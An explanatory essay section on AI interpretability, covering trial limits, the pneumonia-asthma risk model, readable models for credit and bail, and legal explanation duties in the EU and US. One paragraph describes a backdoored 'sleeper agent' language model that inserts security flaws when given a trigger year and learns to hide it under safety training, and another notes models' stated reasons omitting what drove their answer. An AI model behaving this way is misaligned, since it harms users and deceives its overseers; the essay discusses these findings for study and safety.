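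Zerilli and colleagues also consider the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people. They reply that a supreme court can too, and that the standard should depend on the stakes, whoever or whatever makes the decision. This answers the point about scale but not the problem that copies of a model share the same faults. Suppose two doctors each have a 10% chance of missing a certain fracture, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that both miss it is 1%. If two hospitals instead use identical copies of a model that misses 10% of such fractures, the second opinion only repeats the first, and the chance stays at 10%. Doctors who trained together also share some blind spots, but not all.

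### What a trial can miss

Even a large trial can miss rare failures. A system that fails in 3 of every 1,000 cases has about a 5% chance of getting through a trial of 1,000 cases without a failure. This calculation assumes that later cases will resemble those in the trial.

Barez and colleagues describe an extreme example, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only the earlier date could run a million trials and find nothing wrong. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, and some of it taught the model to conceal the behaviour better. Other researchers later found that a linear probe of the model's activations could detect with almost perfect accuracy whether the trigger was active. Looking inside the model helped,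 and did not require a full explanation of it, but these researchers knew what they were looking for.

Software also differs from a drug because it can change after its trial. Barez and colleagues point out that if a model keeps learning from its users or surroundings, the test results describe an earlier version of it. A hospital that accepts London's argument would need to repeat some of the tests after each change.

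### The asthma patients

A trial or accuracy test can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the 1990s to test whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients.

The researchers scored each model by how often it gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. On one set of patients, neural networks scored 86%, while logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted facts about each patient, scored 77%. The team still judged the networks too dangerous to use.

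The warning came from a less accurate system that learned explicit rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death, the pattern Lipton describes. Doctors had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and without hospital treatment their risk would have been much higher.

Suppose there are 1,000 such patients, of whom 50 die with intensive care and 200 would die at home. A model that estimates their risk at 5% matches the records, but if a hospital uses that estimate to send them home, 150 more people die. An accuracy test would not reveal the danger, because the patients in the test had also received intensive care. A model that gave the more useful estimate of 20% would even score worse on the test.

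The team assumed the networks had learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but could not tell what other patterns needed correcting. Caruana and colleagues suggest that pregnant women might also receive extra care, in which case a network could learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home.

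Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. It calculates a risk score by adding separate terms:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for pairs of facts

Each f is a graph that shows how much one fact raises or lowers the score. The age graph, for example, rises from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those aged 85 and over. The model has 46 such graphs and ten coloured maps that show the effects of pairs of facts.

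The asthma graph again lowered the risk, but now a doctor could see this and change it. In an invented example, the other details of a patient with asthma give a score of −2.1, which the formula from the loan network turns into a risk of 11%. If the asthma graph subtracts 0.25 from this score, her risk falls to 9%, and a hospital that admits everyone above 10% sends her home. If a doctor redraws the graph so that asthma adds 0.25 instead, her risk becomes 14% and the hospital admits her.

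The model also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* says that the original neural network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had not learned them. Reading the rule-based system had therefore exposed one danger in the data but missed others.

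The readable model was more accurate on these patients than three other methods, scoring 85.8% compared with 84.3% for logistic regression and 84.6% and 84.9% for two less readable methods. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about two percentage points on the same data, so the new model, which beat it by 1.5 points, came close to them.

London interprets the case differently. He points out that the networks were right about the risk under normal care, and could have helped find patients who needed more than normal care. The mistake was to use that prediction to decide who needed hospital care at all. A trial of this use might have exposed the mistake, but only after the hospital had sent some patients with asthma home. A doctor who read the rule could see the danger before anyone was harmed, but she needed medical knowledge to do so, because the model did not show why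 asthma patients had survived.

### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build readable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation usually comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the two always worked in the same way, nobody would need the original. If they agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and a user may not know which cases those are.

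As with replacement models, an explanation can match all of a model's predictions and still be unfaithful. Suppose a model uses people's age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race, to predict whether they will be arrested again. An imitation that uses race might make similar predictions, but it would be wrong to conclude that the original uses race too. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use in bail and parole decisions.

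COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, and the company keeps its formula secret. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years if any of these rules applies:

- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County in Florida, this model was about as accurate as COMPAS. It is also easier to use correctly. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. Someone who disputes a prediction from the short model needs to check only age, sex and criminal record.

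A computer chose these rules from the data. The program looked for the list that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the share of wrong predictions by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem, but the program solved it for the Florida data in less than a minute.

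Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data organised into meaningful categories such as age and income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Readable results helped the team find mistakes in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more. Rudin wrote that she had never found a high-stakes problem that required a completely opaque model. She suggests that organisations that introduce an opaque model should at least have to report how accurate a readable alternative would be.

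Rudin's strongest examples do not settle the matter for neural networks. COMPAS is not a neural network, and Rudin says people could probably read it if its owner published the formula. Matching COMPAS's accuracy also doesn't show a readable model is accurate enough for a court to use. Images and ordinary language don't come in columns such as age and income. Rudin says developers can make image models somewhat readable without losing accuracy, but nobody has built a readable language model that matches the best opaque ones. OpenAI's sparse language models are easier to read than ordinary ones but need far more computation.

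Readable models are also less common than they could be, for practical reasons. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, and that most people who use it never try to build a readable model. Rudin adds that companies can charge for a secret formula but would struggle to sell a model made of three rules that anyone can copy.

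### Do explanations help the people who use them?

If a hospital has to use an opaque model, even an imperfect explanation might help its doctors. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can give doctors a better working understanding of a system, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions.

Whether explanations help doctors do better than the system alone depends on which advice the doctors reject as a result. Suppose a system diagnoses 80 of 100 cases correctly, and a doctor is always right when she rejects a wrong diagnosis and always wrong when she rejects a right one. If the explanations lead her to reject 10 of the 20 wrong diagnoses and 2 of the 80 right ones, she gets 88 cases right. If they lead her to reject 10 of each, or to accept everything, she gets 80 right, the same as the system alone.

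In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce the harm from a biased AI model. Clinicians diagnosed patients from written descriptions and chest X-rays. Each clinician received advice from a reasonably accurate model on some cases and from a deliberately biased one on others. One biased model, for example, gave too much weight to a patient's age. A randomly chosen group of clinicians also saw explanations, which were images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The accurate model improved the clinicians' diagnoses, and the biased one made them considerably worse. The explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model.

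Highlighted images may be poor explanations. Rudin shows two that look almost the same for one photograph of a dog, one highlighting the evidence that it was a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it was a flute. Such images show which parts of a picture a network uses but not how it uses them, so a doctor could easily mistake a biased diagnosis for a sound one if both depend on the lungs. The study is therefore stronger evidence against highlighted images than against the graphs that Caruana and colleagues used, which would have shown the weight given to age directly.

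People may also be too easily satisfied by explanations. Zerilli and colleagues recount a 1978 experiment in which people were more likely to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person added "because I have to make copies", although that was true of everyone in the queue. An explanation that makes users more willing to accept advice can thus seem successful even if it contains no useful information. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to include wrong advice in their tests and see whether users reject it.

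### Four uses of AI

Barez and colleagues argue that developers should generally be allowed to release AI services that meet "rigorously defined pragmatic thresholds", without first explaining everything inside them. They argue that waiting for complete understanding would delay useful applications and prevent researchers from learning from real use. Partial understanding and strong safeguards may already be enough for general services. A shop could require that its customer service system give wrong answers in fewer than 2% of test conversations and pass any complaint to a person.

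They make an exception for high-stakes uses, which include most of those in dispute. These uses differ in ways that affect how far good test results can replace understanding:

| Use | Can people undo a mistake? | How soon do they notice it? | Do conditions change? | Who might contest the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes, by starting another game | Usually during the game | The rules stay the same, but opponents can try unusual positions | Hardly anyone |
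| Radiology aid | Often not, if a disease gets worse | Sometimes after months or years | Yes, with new scanners and patients | The patient or another doctor |
| Loan decision | Partly, if the bank reconsiders | After years, or never if the bank refused | Yes, with the economy | The applicant |
| Autonomous agent | Depends on what it can do | At once, or only after damage | Yes, with every new task or website | Anyone it affects, if they know about it |

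A chess engine only needs to be reliable. Anyone can test it over thousands of games, and a hidden weakness like the one found in the Go program KataGo would only lose the user a game. Nobody needs to know why it chose a move unless they want to learn from it.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* cites a 2019 analysis of 25 studies, which found that deep learning systems diagnosed medical images about as well as health professionals. But Rudin describes a network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays, which identified the type of machine and not the patient's illness. If hospitals give portable X-rays mainly to patients who are too ill to move, this shortcut works until a hospital changes its equipment or practices. A radiologist who examines every scan can catch some of the resulting mistakes, but one who checks only the scans the system marks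 as suspicious won't see the diseases it misses.

A bank has less chance to learn from its mistakes. If it refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants, it finds out which of the other 700 repay their loans, but not how many of the 300 would have. Its records therefore can't show whether the system was right to refuse them. An applicant also needs to know why she was refused in order to challenge the decision or correct an error. Rudin's argument applies well here because loan data consists of categories such as income and debt. A bank that prefers an opaque model should be able to show how much accuracy it gains.

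Contesting a decision matters even more when doctors judge that further treatment would be futile. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that such disputes often arise because families don't know what doctors expect, or whether the real reason for stopping treatment is futility or a shortage of resources. Even an accurate prediction of death would not show a family which reason applies, though greater accuracy might make up for some loss of transparency.

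Test results are least reassuring for an autonomous agent with wide powers, because it keeps encountering situations that nobody tested. Barez and colleagues think mechanistic analysis is most necessary for detecting intentions that don't show in a model's output, confirming that a model lacks a certain ability, or obtaining guarantees that extend beyond the tested inputs. People might want all three for an agent that can move money or change important software, but no existing method reliably provides them. People can still limit what the agent can do. A company could let it prepare payments but require a person to approve them, or let it edit copies of files while keeping the originals. The company would still not understand the agent's decisions, but it could stop or undo more of the bad ones.

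## What explanations does the law require, and can they be given?

When a bank turns down a loan application, European Union and United States law can entitle the applicant to an explanation, but neither requires the bank to show how its network computed the answer. Laws on AI in credit, medicine and employment mostly require something narrower than what interpretability researchers look for, such as a reason the applicant can dispute or enough background for a doctor to check the software's advice. Organisations can often give such an explanation for a network that nobody understands, but it is harder to be sure the explanation is true.

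### The EU's AI Act

The strictest duties in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, choose between job applicants or monitor workers. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. The instructions must also describe features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so the Act seems to allow for systems without such features.

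Article 14 requires developers to build the system so that people can oversee it. The overseer needs to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, avoid trusting it automatically, and be able to overrule or stop it. For example, a loan officer might know that a system is less accurate for self-employed applicants and overrule a surprisingly low score for one of them, without needing to know what any neuron does.

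Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers most high-risk uses, including credit and employment, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank that refused her a loan might reply that the system's score counted most, that an officer also checked her payslips, and that her debts were the main problem.

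The EU has postponed many of these duties through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The start date for Article 86 is less clear. An older copy of the text, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, gives its original date as 2 August 2026, and the article is not in the chapter that sets out the duties for high-risk systems. But it applies only to those systems, so a bank could argue that nobody can rely on it until those duties take effect.

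### A phone contract for €10 a month

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025).

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score suggested that her credit was very good, so the explanation seemed to contradict the decision.

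A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after it scored CK, so that CK could check the explanation.

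The Court of Justice ruled that customers have a right to learn the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a concise form that they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The right exists mainly to let people contest a decision, and a formula may not help them do that. An applicant who received the loan network's formulas could calculate her own risk, but she might not see what she could change to get the loan.

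The explanation must let CK understand which of her personal data the agency used. The Court suggested that the court in Vienna could also accept an account of how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it disclosed, the agency must explain the difference.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this argument must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria therefore cannot keep a general rule that denies access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A regulator that sees the method could also check whether the explanation given to the customer is true.

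The Court mainly requires that an explanation describe what the company actually did and that it be short. For a large network, these two demands may conflict. The Court added that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it, but Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a short description of a trained network always exists. If they are right, a lender may be unable to describe the whole procedure both truthfully and concisely. It could still say truthfully what would have changed the answer, because that only requires running the network again with different data.

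### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, a lender must normally tell an applicant about a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must give the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't say only that she didn't meet its internal standards or reach the necessary score. The official commentary on the rule requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, and the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

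The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, published guidance on how this duty applies to complex models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders not to use complex algorithms if this meant they could not give specific and accurate reasons. A later circular warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from a sample form if it was not the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

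The withdrawal removed the regulator's interpretation but did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give accurate reasons whatever model they use. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. But lenders now have less official advice on whether their explanations are good enough.

Bank regulators have separate guidance on whether a bank should trust the models it uses. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced the 2011 version. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to have independent experts challenge a model, compare its estimates with what later happens, and keep checking whether conditions have changed. If it isn't practical to examine a model's theoretical basis, a bank can use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others. A bank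 that buys a model may not receive the code or data, but the agencies still advise it to learn about the model's design and performance.

The guidance is not compulsory. The agencies write that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. It covers ordinary neural networks, such as one that estimates the risk of default, but not generative AI (including language models) or agents. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, the national bank regulator, also withdrew separate 1997 guidance on credit scoring and announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative models and agents.

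### One refusal under both sets of rules

The applicant whom the loan network refused earns 3,000 a month, pays 1,200 on debts and has been in her job for two years. If she lives in the EU and the network alone makes the decision, she can ask for an explanation under the GDPR. The bank can change one fact at a time, run the network again and tell her truthfully that it would have accepted her in any of these cases:

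- Her debt payments were 1,120 or less.
- Her income was at least about 3,260.
- She had been in her job for at least two years and eight months.

She can then correct a mistake, ask for a person to review the decision, or pay off some debt and apply again. If a loan officer makes the final decision, her rights under the GDPR depend on how much weight the officer gives the score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice treated a score as an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. If the officer gives the score only a little weight, Article 86 of the AI Act could still entitle her to an explanation.

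An American bank could write that her debts are too high for her income and that she has not been in her job long enough. It would not have to tell her that debt payments of 1,120 would have been acceptable. This letter may be less useful to her, but it commits the bank to a claim about which reasons mattered most.

Whether the bank can support that claim depends on the kind of model. If the bank uses its hand-written limit of 35%, it can say that her debts take up 40% of her income, and this is certainly the true reason because the rule contains nothing else. A readable model that adds up points for several facts also shows exactly how much each fact contributed, as in the graphs that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia patients.

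For a neural network, the bank would probably use an attribution method, which divides up the difference between her score and a comparison score among the inputs. The commentary on Regulation B accepts two comparisons for scoring systems, one with applicants who only just passed and one with all applicants. Suppose the figures are as follows:

| | Monthly income | Debt payments | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
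| This applicant | 3,000 | 1,200 | 2 |
| Average for those who only just passed | 3,000 | 1,100 | 2.5 |
| Average for all applicants | 3,500 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Added to her score, compared with those who only just passed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Added to her score, compared with all applicants | 0.78 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

In this range, every extra 100 in debt payments adds 0.5 to the network's score, and every year less in the job adds 0.6. Her main problem is therefore her debts if she is compared with people who only just passed, and her short time in the job if she is compared with all applicants. Both calculations are correct.

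With only three inputs, the bank could list every reason. If a network has 200 inputs and the letter gives four reasons, the choice of comparison may determine which four the applicant sees. In larger networks, the effect of one input also depends on the others, so two attribution methods may disagree even when they use the same comparison. The bank can check that changing an input changes the score, so these reasons are more than guesses. But they do not show what the network does between the input and the score, or whether it is right to treat a short time in a job as a risk.

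A language model could read the whole application, including bank statements, and write the most convincing letter of all. If it writes that her debts are too high, the letter is specific, concise and easy to understand. But the experiments with hints showed that a model's stated reasons can leave out what changed its answer.

The bank could test the letter by running the model many times, since its answers can vary from one run to the next. Suppose the model refuses the original application in 95 of 100 runs, in 90 when the bank lowers her debt payments to 1,000, and in only 30 when the bank changes her postcode. The letter would then have left out what seems to be the main reason, which Regulation B does not allow. The postcode may also stand in for race, which would raise a question of illegal discrimination.

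Such tests can expose a false reason, but only if the bank thinks to change the right detail. Looking inside the model might suggest other details to test. But the bank can't do this if it rents a model whose weights are private, and even researchers who have the weights often can't trace how the model reached an answer.

### Checking the advice without the reasoning

A different approach is to give someone enough information to reach their own conclusion. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses this idea to decide which medical software it regulates as a device. Software that advises health professionals is exempt if it meets four conditions set by Congress. One is that the professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

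The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used and how well it performed. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and note any missing data. The FDA requires that doctors be able to review the basis for the software's advice, however complex or secret the software is. Software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the doctor is unlikely to have time for that review.

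One example in the guidance is a program that recommends what to do after a routine mammogram, based on the patient's records and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, and the doctor has time to think. The program still fails to meet the guidance's standard because it doesn't show her which facts about the patient it uses or which of them most influenced the recommendation. She also lacks the details about the training and test data she needs to judge whether the results apply to her patients.

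A program that fails the test remains a medical device, so the FDA can oversee its safety and effectiveness, but it is not banned. Software that analyses medical images is also a device, however good its explanations are, because another condition of the exemption excludes it. The FDA therefore treats a doctor's ability to check the advice as a reason for less regulation, not as a requirement for all medical AI.

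A developer could meet part of the test by listing the facts that most influenced a network's recommendation, but the guidance sets no standard for how faithful the list must be. The readable pneumonia model could provide an exact list, but the FDA might consider the decision to admit a patient too urgent for the exemption.

California has taken a similar approach to dismissals with the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, it takes effect on 1 July 2027 and forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision using the same data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer can't use the output if the reviewer fails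 to corroborate it or finds it misleading. Courts will probably have to define "primarily relies", because the law does not.

The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reads timecards and reports that an employee is often absent. If a reviewer finds that she was on legally protected leave, the employer can't use the report to discipline her. The reviewer can learn about the leave from her file without knowing how the system works.

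After disciplining or dismissing an employee, the employer must notify them that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result. On request, it must describe the employee's data that the system used, but it need not explain how the system turned that data into a recommendation. A bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring and promotion, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

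A reviewer who corroborates a system's recommendation can miss a bad reason behind it if other evidence supports the same conclusion. Suppose a system recommends dismissing a worker because her pattern of messages resembles that of people who organise unions. The reviewer looks at her file, finds three late arrivals and confirms the dismissal. The law separately forbids employers from using a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punishing them for it, but this reviewer would have no reason to suspect a violation. To find the problem, the employer would have to compare workers with similar records of lateness, or test whether the messages affect the recommendation.

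### Operators of autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

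The directive requires operators and commanders to have a practical understanding of autonomous weapons. Trained operators must find the controls easy to understand, see the system's state, and know how to switch its functions on and off. They and their commanders must also understand how its autonomy works and its limits in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. The department must test the weapon realistically, and senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

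The operator of a ship's missile defence system might know that it fires at fast objects approaching from a certain direction and that decoys can confuse it. She can use this knowledge to decide when to switch the system on, even if she can't explain how it processes a radar signal. It would be much harder to give her an equally short and dependable description of how a language model would choose targets.

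In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed publicly about Anthropic's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, Amodei argued that mass surveillance threatened civil liberties and that the law had not kept up with what AI makes possible. He also argued that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon with research to make the systems more reliable.

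The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a company dictating how the armed forces make operational decisions. When Anthropic kept its two exclusions, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

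Neither side based its public case on whether anyone understands how Claude decides. The Pentagon's argument, about who has authority to judge a weapon, would apply equally to a system that engineers understood completely. Amodei's argument was about reliability, which the Pentagon could partly measure through the tests its directive already requires. But an enemy would look for situations the tests had left out, as Wang and Gleave's attacking program did when it found a way to beat KataGo.
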